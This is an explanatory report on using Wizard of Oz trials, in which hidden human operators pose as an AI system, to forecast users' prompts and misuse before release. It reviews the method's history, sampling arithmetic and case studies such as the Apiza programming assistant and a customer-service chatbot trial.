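# Wizard of Oz trials as a way to learn what users will ask an AI system before release

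## What a Wizard of Oz trial is and what it assumes

The developer of an AI system has to design its safeguards and tests before anyone has used the product. To decide which requests the system should refuse and which failures testers should look for, the developer has to guess which prompts, or messages, people will send. This is difficult because prompts depend on who uses the system and how it behaves. The same model will receive different prompts as a homework helper in schools than as a late-night companion app, and if it turns out to be good at contracts, people will bring it more contracts. A system's prompt distribution is the kinds of prompts it receives and how often each kind occurs.

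A Wizard of Oz trial is one way to get early evidence about what users will ask an AI system. Participants use a system that appears to be automatic, while a hidden operator, called the wizard, writes some or all of the replies. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, in which the Wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working a device from behind a screen.

Designers of talking computers met the same difficulty decades before chatbots. *Design by simulation* (1997), part of the EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, describes it as a vicious circle in which designers need to know what a conversation between a person and a machine is like in order to build the machine, but cannot know until somebody has built it. *Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993) argues against two obvious ways around this, which are recording people talking to each other and studying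 the users of an existing system. Speakers adjust to whoever they think is listening, and a person who would phrase a request to a colleague politely and indirectly may see no reason to be polite to a database. Users of an existing system often adapt to its limits, so a record of its use shows what they have learned to ask and leaves out what they would have liked to ask. This second argument is weaker for a company that already runs a popular chatbot and is about to release a slightly better one than for a company whose product or users are new.

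### How a trial runs

*Results of an Exercise to Collect 'Genuine' Spoken Enquiries Using WOZ Techniques* (Moore and Browning) notes in its definition that the wizard can stand in for a whole system or for one part of it. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) describes a study in which participants read set phrases aloud to "train" a speech recogniser that was really an experimenter typing in another room. The operator can also be an existing large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from text how to write replies, simulating a system not yet built. In this report, "LLM wizard" refers to a model used this way, and "wizard" alone refers to a human.

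Before the first session, the experimenters study the subject matter and write a scenario that gives the participant a role and a goal but no script. *Design by simulation* gives the example of a person who wants to meet Aunt Matilda off a flight from Hong Kong this evening and must work out what to ask. Dahlbäck and colleagues warned that if the instructions list the facts to look up, participants will type the experimenter's phrases instead of their own.

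In the first round, the wizard answers more or less freely. The experimenters use the transcripts to draft a specification of the planned system. In the next round, they have the wizard follow it and act as if he doesn't understand anything the system wouldn't. In principle, they can repeat this until the simulation and specification agree, though the handbook estimates that two or three rounds are usually enough.

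Keeping up the pretence can take a lot of equipment and testing. Dahlbäck's team gave their wizard menus of ready-made replies that would have filled about forty pages, with a quick "Wait ..." to send while he searched. For some applications, they ran twenty to forty pilot sessions before they trusted the set-up. Other trials have been much rougher. Green's students at the University of Michigan, who were designing a home banking service, ran cables down a hallway between offices or linked two computers in the engineering library, where participants often failed to notice that the person playing the bank was in the same room.

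Few standard tools exist for running Wizard of Oz trials. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) reports interviews with twenty people who had run such studies. All the researchers among them had used software they made themselves. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) reviews the reusable tools and finds that they seldom last more than a few years. Two trials may therefore differ in much more than their participants and topic.

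After the session the experimenters explain the deception. Dahlbäck's team also offered to destroy the transcript of anyone who objected. Kelley (2018) acknowledges in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* that some experimenters tell participants about the wizard in advance. However, this gives up the appearance of an automatic system.

### Where the method came from

Schlögl and colleagues trace the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk by having a human simulate it. Green and Wei-Haas instead trace it to Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University in 1975, under the label "experimenter in the loop". They treat IBM's "listening typewriter", a simulated dictation machine, as the first application. In 1985 they knew of only four published applications, which did not include the kiosk.

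Green and Wei-Haas credit the name "Wizard of Oz" to J. F. Kelley, a student of Chapanis who was developing a calendar program that took plain English. Kelley recalls coining it around 1980, and adds that a real curtain hid him from his participants. The name appeared in print in 1982 and in Kelley's thesis in 1983. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) gives a definition close to the modern one. Participants have the impression that the program understands English as well as a person would, while the experimenter secretly intercepts the messages and supplies answers where the program cannot.

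How far the results of these trials apply depends partly on what the trials were meant to do. Of the twenty practitioners whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed, thirteen had used the method to explore design ideas, and eight said it was valuable for collecting data, often to build a dialogue system. A few had compared designs or evaluated components. Forecasting misuse was not among these purposes, so a developer who runs a Wizard of Oz trial to prepare safeguards is using a design method for something its usual practitioners did not have in mind.

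### Coverage, prevalence and severity

The question "What will users ask?" can refer to any of three quantities, and a trial that measures one may be useless for measuring another.

A method's coverage is the share of the kinds of prompts users send after release that it found beforehand. If users send eighty kinds in a product's first year and a trial had found sixty of them, the trial's coverage was 75 per cent. Analysts can calculate coverage only after release, and the figure depends on how finely they sort the prompts. They could count medical questions as one kind or forty, and coarse sorting makes any method look good. High coverage is easier to reach when the task is narrow. Kelley's calendar users had largely stopped introducing new words after ten sessions, but a general-purpose assistant isn't limited to one such task.

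Prevalence is how often a kind of prompt or behaviour occurs, as a share of all prompts, conversations or users. The choice of unit can change the figure a great deal, since one person may send hundreds of prompts of a kind that no one else sends.

Severity is the harm that a single occurrence could do. It depends on the reply as much as on the prompt. A request for help with a poison is not dangerous if the system can't provide useful information about poisons, and a human wizard's ignorance of the subject doesn't indicate what the model can provide.

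If a kind of prompt has prevalence p (the share of conversations it makes up) and severity h (the average harm per occurrence), its expected harm over N conversations is N × p × h. Suppose one kind occurs once in a hundred conversations and does 1 unit of harm, while another occurs once in a million and does 100,000 units. The second accounts for ten times as much expected harm, but a developer who ranks problems by frequency will place it below the first.

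A small trial is also likely to miss rare kinds of prompt. The chance that a kind of prompt with prevalence p appears at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dahlbäck's team had collected about 150 dialogues, a respectable number for this kind of work. With n = 150, a kind that occurs in one conversation in a hundred has a 78 per cent chance of appearing. For one in a thousand the chance falls to 14 per cent, and for one in ten thousand to 1.5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that last kind, the experimenters would need about 30,000 conversations, yet it would appear about a hundred times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that participants send each kind of prompt exactly as often as later users will.

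A trial's design, as well as its size, limits what it can measure. Experimenters can raise coverage by writing varied scenarios or inviting participants to try whatever comes to mind, but this spoils the trial as a measure of prevalence. If they give half the participants a task about refunds, half the conversations will be about refunds, however often customers ask about them later. Assessing severity calls for a different approach. A single toxicologist may, in an afternoon, think of a request that would be catastrophic if the system complied, without learning how often users will make it, if ever.

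### Misuse and red-teaming

Misuse is the use of a system to cause harm or to obtain what its rules forbid. Often only one of these applies. A stalker can ask about train times, which no rule forbids, and a teenager can coax an assistant to swear, which injures nobody. Intent is also hard to judge from a transcript. To illustrate their software, Green and Wei-Haas made up a session in which a customer of the simulated home bank types "This is a stickup" and the wizard replies that a stickup is not a legal operation. Anyone who counts misuse in transcripts needs a rule for how to classify jokes like this.

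In red-teaming, the organiser tells people or programs to make a system fail or do harm. Participants in a Wizard of Oz trial normally have an ordinary task, and any misuse is their own idea. A red team may therefore find an attack that no participant would have thought of, but because its members attack on instruction, their attempts don't measure how many users will try the same thing.

### Five assumptions

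A developer who reads the transcripts of a trial as a forecast of a released system's prompts is assuming five things.

1. Belief: participants take the system for a machine. Someone who suspects that a bank clerk is reading along may not ask how to hide an account from her husband.
2. Fidelity: the wizard replies as the model would, in speed, ability, errors and refusals. A traveller who gets a quick, correct answer about trains goes on to ask about hotels, and one who waits a minute for a wrong answer gives up.
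3. Sample: recruited participants, the people whom researchers ask or pay to take part, resemble the real users who will later come for purposes of their own. A homework helper that its makers tried out on university students will meet twelve-year-olds.
4. Motive: participants want what later users will want, and that includes the users who mean harm. A volunteer pretending to search for a lost phone has no former girlfriend whose phone he would like to track.
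5. Stability: prompts do not change as users learn the system or as new versions appear. The owner of a new voice assistant may ask it for everything in the first week and, by the second month, only for kitchen timers.

The three targets depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Coverage only requires that someone in the trial sends each kind of prompt, so an unrepresentative group can still do well if it is varied. Prevalence requires the right proportions, and a sample with too many students or too few thieves will get them wrong however long the trial runs.

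Practitioners have given most of their attention to belief and fidelity. *Design by simulation* sets three preconditions for a useful trial. First, a human must be able to imitate the planned system in a realistic time, which rules out heavy database work. Second, the experimenters must be able to specify the system's behaviour in detail, ideally including the kinds of mistakes it makes. Third, users must believe the system is real. The first two concern fidelity and the third belief. The practitioners Schlögl and colleagues interviewed raised similar concerns. Of the twenty, nine mentioned delays on the wizard's side, seven the difficulty of hiding the wizard, and seven the difficulty of keeping the wizard's answers consistent.

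Dahlbäck and colleagues considered both motive and stability. They set aside change over time by simulating a system for one-time or occasional users, since regular users would already have adapted to it. On motive, they conceded that their participants were playing a part. Someone pretending to buy a holiday in Greece, for example, may stop comparing the alternatives early because she wants to finish the session. The researchers expected role-play to damage evidence about people's goals and plans much more than evidence about their pronouns, which speakers hardly choose deliberately. In the terms of the field, the pronouns would have better ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in the study would match behaviour in the setting the study is about. This limitation was acceptable to Dahlbäck's team because they were studying syntax and the structure of dialogue. A developer preparing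 safeguards, however, needs evidence about goals and plans to learn what people will try to get from the system. Dahlbäck and colleagues advised caution about such evidence when participants are role-playing.

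## What Wizard of Oz trials have drawn out of users

Experimenters in a Wizard of Oz trial give participants a task, so the transcript mixes what participants want with what the experimenters told them to want. A developer needs to know how the experimenters ran the trial before using the transcript to predict what users will ask.

Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, hired 30 professional programmers to write code with help from a virtual assistant called Apiza. Apiza answered questions about an application programming interface (API), the set of functions through which one program uses another. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 Dutch speakers chat with what appeared to be customer-service bots. They collected the conversations before ChatGPT's release, so participants had not yet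 learned from it what a chatbot could do.

### From the task to the transcript

Eberhart and colleagues wrote programming tasks for two libraries the participants had never used. Fifteen programmers worked with libssh, which handles secure network connections, and fifteen used Allegro to add sound, a score display and other features to a simple video game. The researchers chose new features over repairs to existing code, and left function names out of the instructions where they could, so the programmers would have to ask. Labat and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios about airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies, and gave each participant twelve. Half described something unpleasant and half were neutral. None described good news, because people in a pilot study had found it unnatural to contact a customer-service bot about it.

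The cover story has to convince participants that the machine is real. The programmers read that Apiza was an "advanced AI" that could discuss the library in natural language, both in outline and in detail. They could search the web for general questions about the C programming language, but the researchers barred them from the library's documentation, so Apiza was their only permitted source of answers about the library. In the customer-service trial, participants received a letter saying they would chat with several autonomous agents. It did not mention the human operators or the study's purpose, which was to examine the emotions in customers' messages.

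Six wizards played Apiza. They knew C but were as new to the two libraries as the programmers were, so they had a tool for searching the documentation and copying parts of it into a reply. They were told to answer as quickly and correctly as they could. They didn't have to sound robotic, but they could never admit to being human. The researchers used several wizards to collect a variety of ways of answering. When three programmers opened with roughly the same question about keyboard input, one received an excerpt from the documentation about a variable, another the name of a function to start with, and the third a complete code example. The same wizard wrote the first two replies. This variety is useful for designing a dialogue system, but it makes prompts harder to forecast, because a programmer who already has working code will ask something different next from one who has a puzzling paragraph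 about a variable.

The customer-service wizards, eight students with an hour's training, also typed freely, but they had to label each message with its strategy, such as apology, explanation or irony, before sending it. They also steered each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending that the experimenters had set in advance and hidden from the participant, so some of the bots' rudeness and incomprehension was deliberate.

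For every session, Eberhart and colleagues kept the conversation, the programmer's code, the surveys and a list of the websites the programmer had visited. They learned from the list that five of the thirty programmers had broken the rules by looking up API questions on the web, which they could not have learned from the chat log alone. The company behind a released assistant likewise never sees the questions that users take elsewhere.

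Deception complicates consent, because people can't agree to talk to a hidden human without learning that the human is there. Labat and colleagues had participants consent based on the misleading letter. At the end, a questionnaire asked whether they had realised that a human was answering. About a quarter strongly suspected it or were sure. A second letter then disclosed the operators and the study's interest in emotions, and participants had seven days to withdraw their data before the researchers anonymised it. A university ethics committee had approved the plan. The right to withdraw is hard to object to, but it could hinder a developer looking for misuse. Participants who typed something shameful have the most reason to delete it, and those may be the messages the developer most needs to see.

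The same trial ran into a privacy problem that a released system will also have. The researchers gave everyone a fictional customer profile and repeatedly told them not to share personal information. Some participants still typed details that were not in the profile, and it was unclear whether these were real or invented. The researchers replaced these details with placeholders before publishing the conversations.

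The last step is to sort the messages by kind. The API study collected 1,947 messages from users and wizards. Because one message can contain a greeting, a complaint and a question, the researchers split them into 3,183 shorter units, each with a single purpose. They then labelled each unit in four ways, including by the type of API knowledge it concerned. One author did the labelling and discussed doubtful cases with another, so there is no measure of how often two people labelling independently would have agreed.

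Labat and colleagues had three people label the same 838 messages and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Gratitude scored 0.96, probably because people express it with a few obvious words, while confusion scored 0.28. A developer can therefore trust this trial's count of thank-yous but should be wary of its count of confused users. Participants' labels for their own messages also differed notably from those of outside readers, particularly for fear and relief, which participants often reported when no reader had noticed them.

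### Testing a machine and collecting its vocabulary

Some trials had purposes other than discovering what people would ask. In *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) examined whether an imperfect dictation machine would still be useful. Participants dictated letters to versions of a simulated machine that recognised 1,000 words, 5,000 words or any word. Some paused between words, while others spoke in runs of words. Simulations of this kind rely on a skilled typist working out of sight at a word processor, as Murray, Arnott and colleagues explain in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*.

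Some versions of the simulated listening typewriter seemed at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. Gould and colleagues concluded that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if its users had to pause after every word. The study tested which limits people would put up with, but it couldn't reveal other uses for the machine because the experimenters had already decided that participants would use it to write letters. The finding about limits also depended on the operator's equipment. A later partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, replaced the ordinary keyboard with machine shorthand, which a trained operator can write at about the speed of speech.

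Kelley's calendar program, CAL, better shows what a trial can reveal about users' language. In the first phase, Kelley secretly filled in for the program and used people's messages to extend its language processor. In the second phase, the program worked alone. Good, Whiteside and colleagues applied a similar procedure to an electronic mail system. Their stated aim was software that could handle more and more of a novice's spontaneous commands without the hidden operator, and they called the result a user-derived interface.

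The processor that came out of Kelley's first phase was simple and did not analyse the grammar of a sentence. According to *CAL a natural language program developed with the OZ paradigm*, it reduced each request in three steps to something the program could act on. Its users were business professionals with no experience of computers, who received a five-minute introduction to the keyboard and screen and a two-page overview instead of a manual. In a controlled test, CAL responded correctly to 86 to 97 per cent of requests to store or retrieve an appointment, depending on how strictly Kelley judged the answers.

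Kelley's trial comes closer to measuring coverage than any other described here. If the first phase had missed much of the language people use about appointments, the program would have failed far more often once it ran without the wizard. It helped that users had so soon run out of new words. The test was narrow, however, because the percentage counts only requests to store or retrieve appointments and leaves out anything else a person might want from a calendar, such as advice on which meeting to skip. The result is good evidence that a trial can find the many ways people word a known request, but much weaker evidence that it will find requests the designer had not thought of.

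### What people asked for and what they misunderstood

The API study could draw out a wider range of requests, though still within one subject. The thirty programmers sent about 32 messages each in sessions of up to ninety minutes. Their messages were terse, totalling 6,743 words, with only 880 different ones. The researchers sorted the questions using a slightly adapted version of an existing list of twelve types of API knowledge. In more than 40 per cent of what they wrote, the programmers asked how to achieve something, as in "How do I play a sound in Allegro?" The next most common questions were about basic facts, such as a function's parameters, and about what a particular function does.

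All twelve types turned up, but five of them appeared no more than three times in the programmers' messages, which is too few to estimate how common they are. The two libraries had 1,376 functions and other components that the researchers could have used as finer labels, and the programmers' messages concerned only 91 of them. That fraction doesn't measure the trial's coverage, because later users wouldn't ask about all 1,376 either. Still, a developer who wanted to know which functions people will struggle with would have learned about only a small part of each library.

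The programmers' assumptions about what Apiza was are more surprising. Some treated it as a search engine and typed strings of keywords. Many avoided pronouns, perhaps because they doubted that Apiza would interpret "it" correctly. Others expected a lot. One asked about the type of a variable in a code sample that Apiza had sent earlier, assuming that it remembered the sample and could reason about it. Another described one of their own variables and asked how it would behave when somebody pressed a key. Some programmers asked general questions about C, though they were allowed to look up the answers on the web. Several asked Apiza to direct them to the official documentation, usually about halfway through, apparently because they were stuck or had lost patience with Apiza.

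A designer working from the API's manual could have predicted most of the how-to questions. The request for a way out of the conversation and the questions that assumed the assistant had a memory would have been harder to foresee. A trial can reveal such misunderstandings in a few dozen sessions, and a developer can act on them without knowing how common they are. Even a few requests for the documentation suggest that the assistant should be able to link to it.

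The customer-service trial recorded how people react when a bot treats them badly. Participants wrote 10,858 messages. About half were neutral in tone, 18.5 per cent expressed a wish, 14.5 per cent gratitude and 7.2 per cent anger. Anger was much more common after the wizard sent something inappropriate, when it made up 24 per cent of the emotions that readers found in the customer's next turn. Explanations from the wizard calmed people more reliably than apologies and sympathy did. Some conversations that wizards steered towards a bad ending ran to more than forty messages, against an average of eleven.

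These messages show how people express anger at a bot, so a developer could use them to prepare one for abuse. But the 7.2 per cent is not a forecast, because the trial's design largely determined how often participants got angry. The experimenters had asked for a negative ending in a third of the conversations, and 73.5 per cent of the angry messages came from that third. That is about 80 angry messages per hundred conversations in that group, 14 per hundred in the rest, and 36 per hundred overall. If a released bot handled only one conversation in ten this badly, and customers reacted as the participants did, the overall rate would fall to about 21 per hundred.

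### On topic or on task?

Eberhart and colleagues recommend the Wizard of Oz method partly because the programmers stuck to the subject. They write in their discussion that over 90 per cent of the programmers' messages were directly related to the API, though by their own labelling the figure was 89 per cent. This might suggest that people will use a specialised assistant for its speciality, in which case a developer could concentrate safeguards and tests there.

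The study's design offers another explanation. The programmers were paid to work through a list of tasks in ninety minutes using an unfamiliar library, and Apiza was the only source they could consult about it. They had little reason or time to ask about anything else. The authors recognise part of this and expect that programmers repairing existing code would have asked more about how that code worked, and that programmers with access to the documentation would have asked fewer basic questions.

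The message counts for individual tasks show how closely the questions followed the instructions. Programmers and wizards exchanged 473 messages on the first Allegro task, adding keyboard controls to the game, but none on the seventh, making the game's window resizable, because nobody got that far. A reader without the task list could mistake that absence of messages for evidence that programmers have no trouble with resizable windows.

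The wording of the tasks may also have affected what programmers asked. The libssh instructions often hinted at the relevant function, so a programmer asked to connect to a server could guess at a function called "ssh_connect". The Allegro instructions were more open-ended. In the libssh group, 60 per cent of programmers' messages concerned a specific component, compared with 47 per cent in the Allegro group, but the Allegro group asked about more different components (54 against 37). Eberhart and colleagues caution that the groups differed in too many other ways to single out one cause. Still, the pattern is consistent with Dahlbäck and colleagues' claim that participants borrow the experimenter's phrases.

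Even the messages that strayed from the API are hard to interpret. One programmer remarked that the day had been hot and asked about the weather where Apiza was. This may have been small talk, which real users do make with machines. But the researchers suggest that such questions could also have been a test of what the system could do, or a performance by someone who knew the transcript would be studied.

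The 89 per cent is therefore best understood as a measure of how well the tasks held people's attention. It is compatible with users asking a released assistant almost nothing but API questions, and also with their turning to it for cover letters and homework as soon as nobody is timing them. Researchers could begin to distinguish these possibilities cheaply by keeping the wizard at the keyboard after the last task and letting participants continue if they liked. Giving programmers the assistant for a month of their ordinary work would be a better test, but few research budgets could cover wizards for that long.

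Labat and colleagues have a somewhat stronger argument for realism, because they can compare their conversations with messages from people who were not playing a part. Most of what their participants wrote was matter-of-fact, and they had seen the same in an earlier collection of customer-support messages from public social media. This supports the realism of the participants' tone but not of their requests, since the experimenters wrote the 208 problems participants brought to the bots.

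### People with problems of their own

A company can run a trial without assigned tasks by putting human operators behind a service that the public uses. Facebook did this with M, an assistant that ran from 2015 to 2018. People came to M with their own errands, so such a service provides better evidence about motive than a laboratory trial. But as with any existing system, its logs would reflect how users adapt to what they can get. If the operators book restaurants promptly and decline to write essays, users will stop asking for essays. Paying operators also limits how many users a company can afford to serve, which makes rare kinds of requests less likely to appear.

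In *Participatory prompting*, Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues (2023) propose a more modest alternative that also avoids deception, an interview in which a researcher sits openly between the participant and a working language model. They object that a human wizard, especially one who improvises, can display abilities that no actual system has. Participants with exaggerated ideas about AI then imagine the rest of the product for themselves. When a real model answers, they react to what the technology can do at the time.

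The session starts from a problem in the participant's own life or work, such as a recent decision that required weighing several criteria. In each turn, the participant says what they want to ask. The researcher rewrites the request using phrases the team has found to improve the model's answers, such as "cite your sources" or "make an example table", and sends it. The participant reads the reply, and the researcher asks whether it was useful, surprising or wrong. Together they decide on the next request. The team chose Microsoft's Bing Chat as the model because it could draw on the web.

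Sarkar and colleagues piloted this method with two people, who completed five or six turns in about an hour. They present the pilot as a test of the procedure and claim no findings from it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (*It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, 2024) later used the method to study how people analyse data with generative AI.

This has clear advantages over giving people a scenario about a lost suitcase when the aim is to learn which jobs they would like an AI system to do. It also needs no false cover story or second letter to correct it. It is less suited to learning what people will type, because the researcher partly shapes the prompts in the transcript. In the pilot, the two participants at first wanted to use short queries like those they would give a search engine, so the team added a line to the script in which the researcher explains that longer, more conversational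 requests are possible. This makes the hour more productive, but it also removes a habit that users of a released system will bring with them. Some of the programmers had shown the same habit when they typed keywords to Apiza.

The paper acknowledges that its method may not reveal where people would have run into trouble without help. To find some of these problems, the researcher asks participants how they would have changed the prompt themselves, but someone who has just watched an expert improve a request is likely to give a better answer than they would have managed alone. The method is also poor at finding misuse, because a participant who wants help with something forbidden would have to tell the researcher sitting next to them.

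## Does it matter what people believe they are talking to?

Developers need to care whether participants in a Wizard of Oz trial realize that a person is replying only if people write different things to a person than to a machine. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass came close to claiming that there is no difference in *The Media Equation* (1996). They argued that people respond to social cues without thinking about where the cues come from, and so treat computers much as they treat each other. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer more highly when it asked for the rating itself than when a second computer asked, as if they were being polite to the first.

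To test whether people write differently when they believe they are talking to a computer, experimenters can give every participant the same replies, but tell some, chosen at random, that a computer is answering and the rest that a person is. Any difference between what the two groups write, beyond chance, then comes from what they believe. Comparing chats with a bot to chats with a person is a poor test because the two partners also differ in speed, knowledge and tone.

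### The same replies under two labels

*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) used this design with 130 undergraduates, who arrived in pairs of strangers of the same gender. Participants imagined that their plane had crashed in the desert and ranked twelve salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by importance for survival. They then discussed the ranking with a partner by text and ranked the items again. The experimenter told some pairs that they would talk to each other, and the other pairs that each person would talk to a computer program. Each participant then went to a separate room, where a program answered them regardless of what they had been told.

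The program created its ranking by changing the participant's according to a fixed rule. For each item, the participant typed a comment, waited, and received a prepared reply. The program chose the reply based on which of them had ranked the item higher, so the reply seemed to answer the comment even though the program didn't use what the participant had typed. The researchers also varied how assertive the partner's replies were. One version of the flashlight reply ended "Put it higher", while the other asked whether the flashlight should "maybe" go higher.

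People who thought they were writing to a fellow student wrote 34.9 words per comment, against 27.9 for those who thought they were writing to a program, and spent 89 seconds on each comment, against 72. Two coders read the transcripts without knowing which partner each participant believed they had, and guessed correctly for 78.7 per cent of them. The coders then listed the clues they had noticed, including compliments, explicit agreement, remarks addressed to the partner and personal details ("I'm a vegetarian"). Conversations with a supposed human contained an average of 11.9 such statements, counting hostile ones as well, against 2.8 in those with a supposed computer. Participants rated the two partners as equally expert, so a low opinion of the computer's knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

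The researchers excluded twelve people who doubted the label, ten with the human label and two with the computer label. This weakens the random assignment, since the human-label group kept only people who found the scripted replies convincing. But the exclusions can't explain the result. If that group had 65 members, and the ten missing ones had behaved exactly like people talking to a computer, including them would have lowered the average only from 11.9 to 10.7.

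For a developer, this difference is mostly one of manner. Talk about the task itself seemed similar under both labels, although Shechtman and Horowitz only observed this casually and did not measure it. It had little room to differ, because the program took everyone through the same twelve items. The experiment suggests that a participant who realizes she is talking to a person will be chattier and friendlier, but we can't tell from it whether she would ask for different things.

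A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students at German universities exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came either from real students, who had written them earlier in a laboratory, or from a language model playing fictional students. The experimenters presented each kind of answer as human to some participants and as AI to others. Participants who thought the partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it. The experiment took place in 2024, when chatbots were already familiar, so inexperience with talking computers can't fully explain the 2003 result.

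### Chatbots and people outside the laboratory

Studies of real services have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their users want help with their own problems, but the conversations differ in more than whether users are told they are talking to a person or a machine.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages sent to LLM chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and formality, 5.3 per cent higher for grammar and 1.4 per cent higher for variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity differed by less than 1 per cent, and these differences were not statistically significant.

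The result fits the label experiments, but belief is only one possible cause. Nobody assigned customers to a bot or a human at random, and those who reached a human may have had different problems. Outsiders can't check this, because the data are private and the paper gives only relative differences. The scores also depend on how one model measures politeness.

The equal scores for informativeness do not show that people ask bots and humans for the same things, because the score measures how much useful detail a message contains. A message about a late parcel can be just as informative as one about a stolen credit card, so two groups of customers could have the same average score while asking about different things.

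Zhang and Yu also describe an earlier study that is closer to a trial in which participants have realised a human is involved. It compared chat service users who knew that humans were working alongside the bot with users who did not. Those who knew wrote more words per message and more complex sentences, mainly because they wanted to make a good impression.

A study of how people adjust their language to a partner's seems at first to contradict all this. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, took conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, and compared them with two collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support. For each feature of language, such as the use of articles or pronouns, Blevins calculated

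convergence = P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

A positive score means people use the feature more than usual right after their partner has used it. Averaged over nine classes of common words, the score was 0.035 for ChatGPT's users, 0.036 for speakers in the everyday dialogues, and about 0.02 for those in the support chats. The scores for nouns were also similar. The main exception was negation, where users followed ChatGPT noticeably more than people followed each other. Blevins concludes that people accommodate a language model much as they would another person.

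This is compatible with Zhang and Yu's result because the formula subtracts each group's usual rate. Suppose customers write "please" in 50 per cent of their replies to human agents, and in 60 per cent of their replies when the agent's message contained "please". With a chatbot, the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. Convergence is 0.10 in both cases, but customers are much less polite to the chatbot. Zhang and Yu measured how polite people are, while Blevins measured how far they match their partner's wording. Neither study isolates the effect of belief, since both compare different people in different conversations.

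Blevins suggests that people unconsciously adjust to a partner's replies if they are fluent and coherent, whoever wrote them. If so, participants in a trial will pick up some of the wizard's vocabulary even if they fully believe the cover story.

*The media inequality* (Mou and Xu, 2017) compared how the same users talked to a chatbot and to a person. Six WeChat users in China each supplied transcripts of their first conversations with Little Ice, a Microsoft chatbot with the personality of a cheeky 17-year-old girl, and with a human friend they did not know well. The researchers had 245 people each read one user's two transcripts, without telling them that the same user appeared in both or that one partner was a bot. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the users' self-disclosure at 4.03 with the friend and 3.30 with Little Ice. They also rated the users as less agreeable and less outgoing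 with the bot.

These chats took place before the users had heard of the study, so nobody was performing for a researcher. But the comparison is weak evidence about belief, because having 245 readers doesn't make up for having only six writers, and the two partners differed in almost every way. One user talked to the friend about student union work, and another introduced his company. People have practical reasons to tell a new colleague about themselves that they don't have with Little Ice.

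### What the agent is called and who sees through it

Trials also differ in how they describe the machine. The programmers who worked with Apiza had read that it was an "advanced AI". Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether such descriptions matter. They told participants that a travel bot was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant", and gave a control group no description. Participants then used the bot to choose flights and a hotel. Hired customer-support workers secretly wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had seen.

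An automatic count of word categories showed no significant differences between the groups, but the toddler and professional descriptions, which other people had rated as warmer, led to longer conversations. These averaged 101 words, compared with 82, and lasted about four minutes longer. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought these participants asked more questions and explored more of what the bot could do, such as whether it had information about checked luggage. A trial with a warm description may therefore reveal kinds of request that a trial with a colder one would miss. The difference might be larger for a general assistant, since the travel task gave participants little reason to talk about anything else.

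The description can also affect who uses the system. Khadpe and colleagues showed the same four descriptions to 80 other people, who never used the bot. They rated their interest in trying it at 2.95 on a five-point scale when the description suggested competence and 1.5 when it did not. Renaming a product after the trial may attract different users from those the developer prepared for.

The researchers asked participants how they thought the bot worked technically, to find out who had seen through the deception. Thirteen answered that a person was behind it, in most cases because the wizard had made a typing error or taken too long. One was "like 90% sure it's not a bot". Khadpe and colleagues give the rate as 10.4 per cent, which is 13 out of 125. But 140 participants remained after the exclusions, so the rate would be 13 out of 153, or 8.5 per cent. Five of the 120 participants in a second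 experiment were suspicious.

These rates are far below the quarter in Labat and colleagues' customer-service trial, but some of the gap may come from how the question was asked. A direct question like Labat's can lead people to think of a hidden human, while an indirect one like Khadpe's can miss people who had doubts but talked about databases in their answers. Because the trials didn't ask the same question, we can't tell from the rates which one hid the human better.

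People may also tend to assume that anything answering them by text is a machine. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026), participants rated how much they agreed that they had chatted with a machine-based agent. The average rating was 5.92 among those who had used a chatbot, 5.12 among those who had communicated with a human through a computer, and 3.10 among those who had met a human face to face.

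Khadpe and colleagues excluded the thirteen suspicious participants from their analysis, which is sensible when testing how a description affects people who believe it. In a trial meant to forecast prompts, excluding them can bias the sample, because suspicion may depend on what the participant asked. Wizards take longer to answer long or unusual requests, and delays are one of the things that gave the wizards away.

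Suppose that 100 of 1,000 participants ask a hard question, one that sends the wizard off to search. Forty of these participants and 64 of the other 900 become suspicious. The researchers exclude all 104, which is again 10.4 per cent. Of the 896 who remain, 60 asked a hard question, so excluding about a tenth of the participants has reduced the measured prevalence of hard questions by a third, from 10 per cent to 6.7. These are the questions the developer is least likely to have thought of. People who know how chatbots work may also be quicker to notice a human, and they may be the same people who would test a released system's limits.

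A developer who finds no request of a certain kind in the remaining transcripts can't rule out that up to 10.4 per cent of the original participants made one, because everyone who did may have been excluded.

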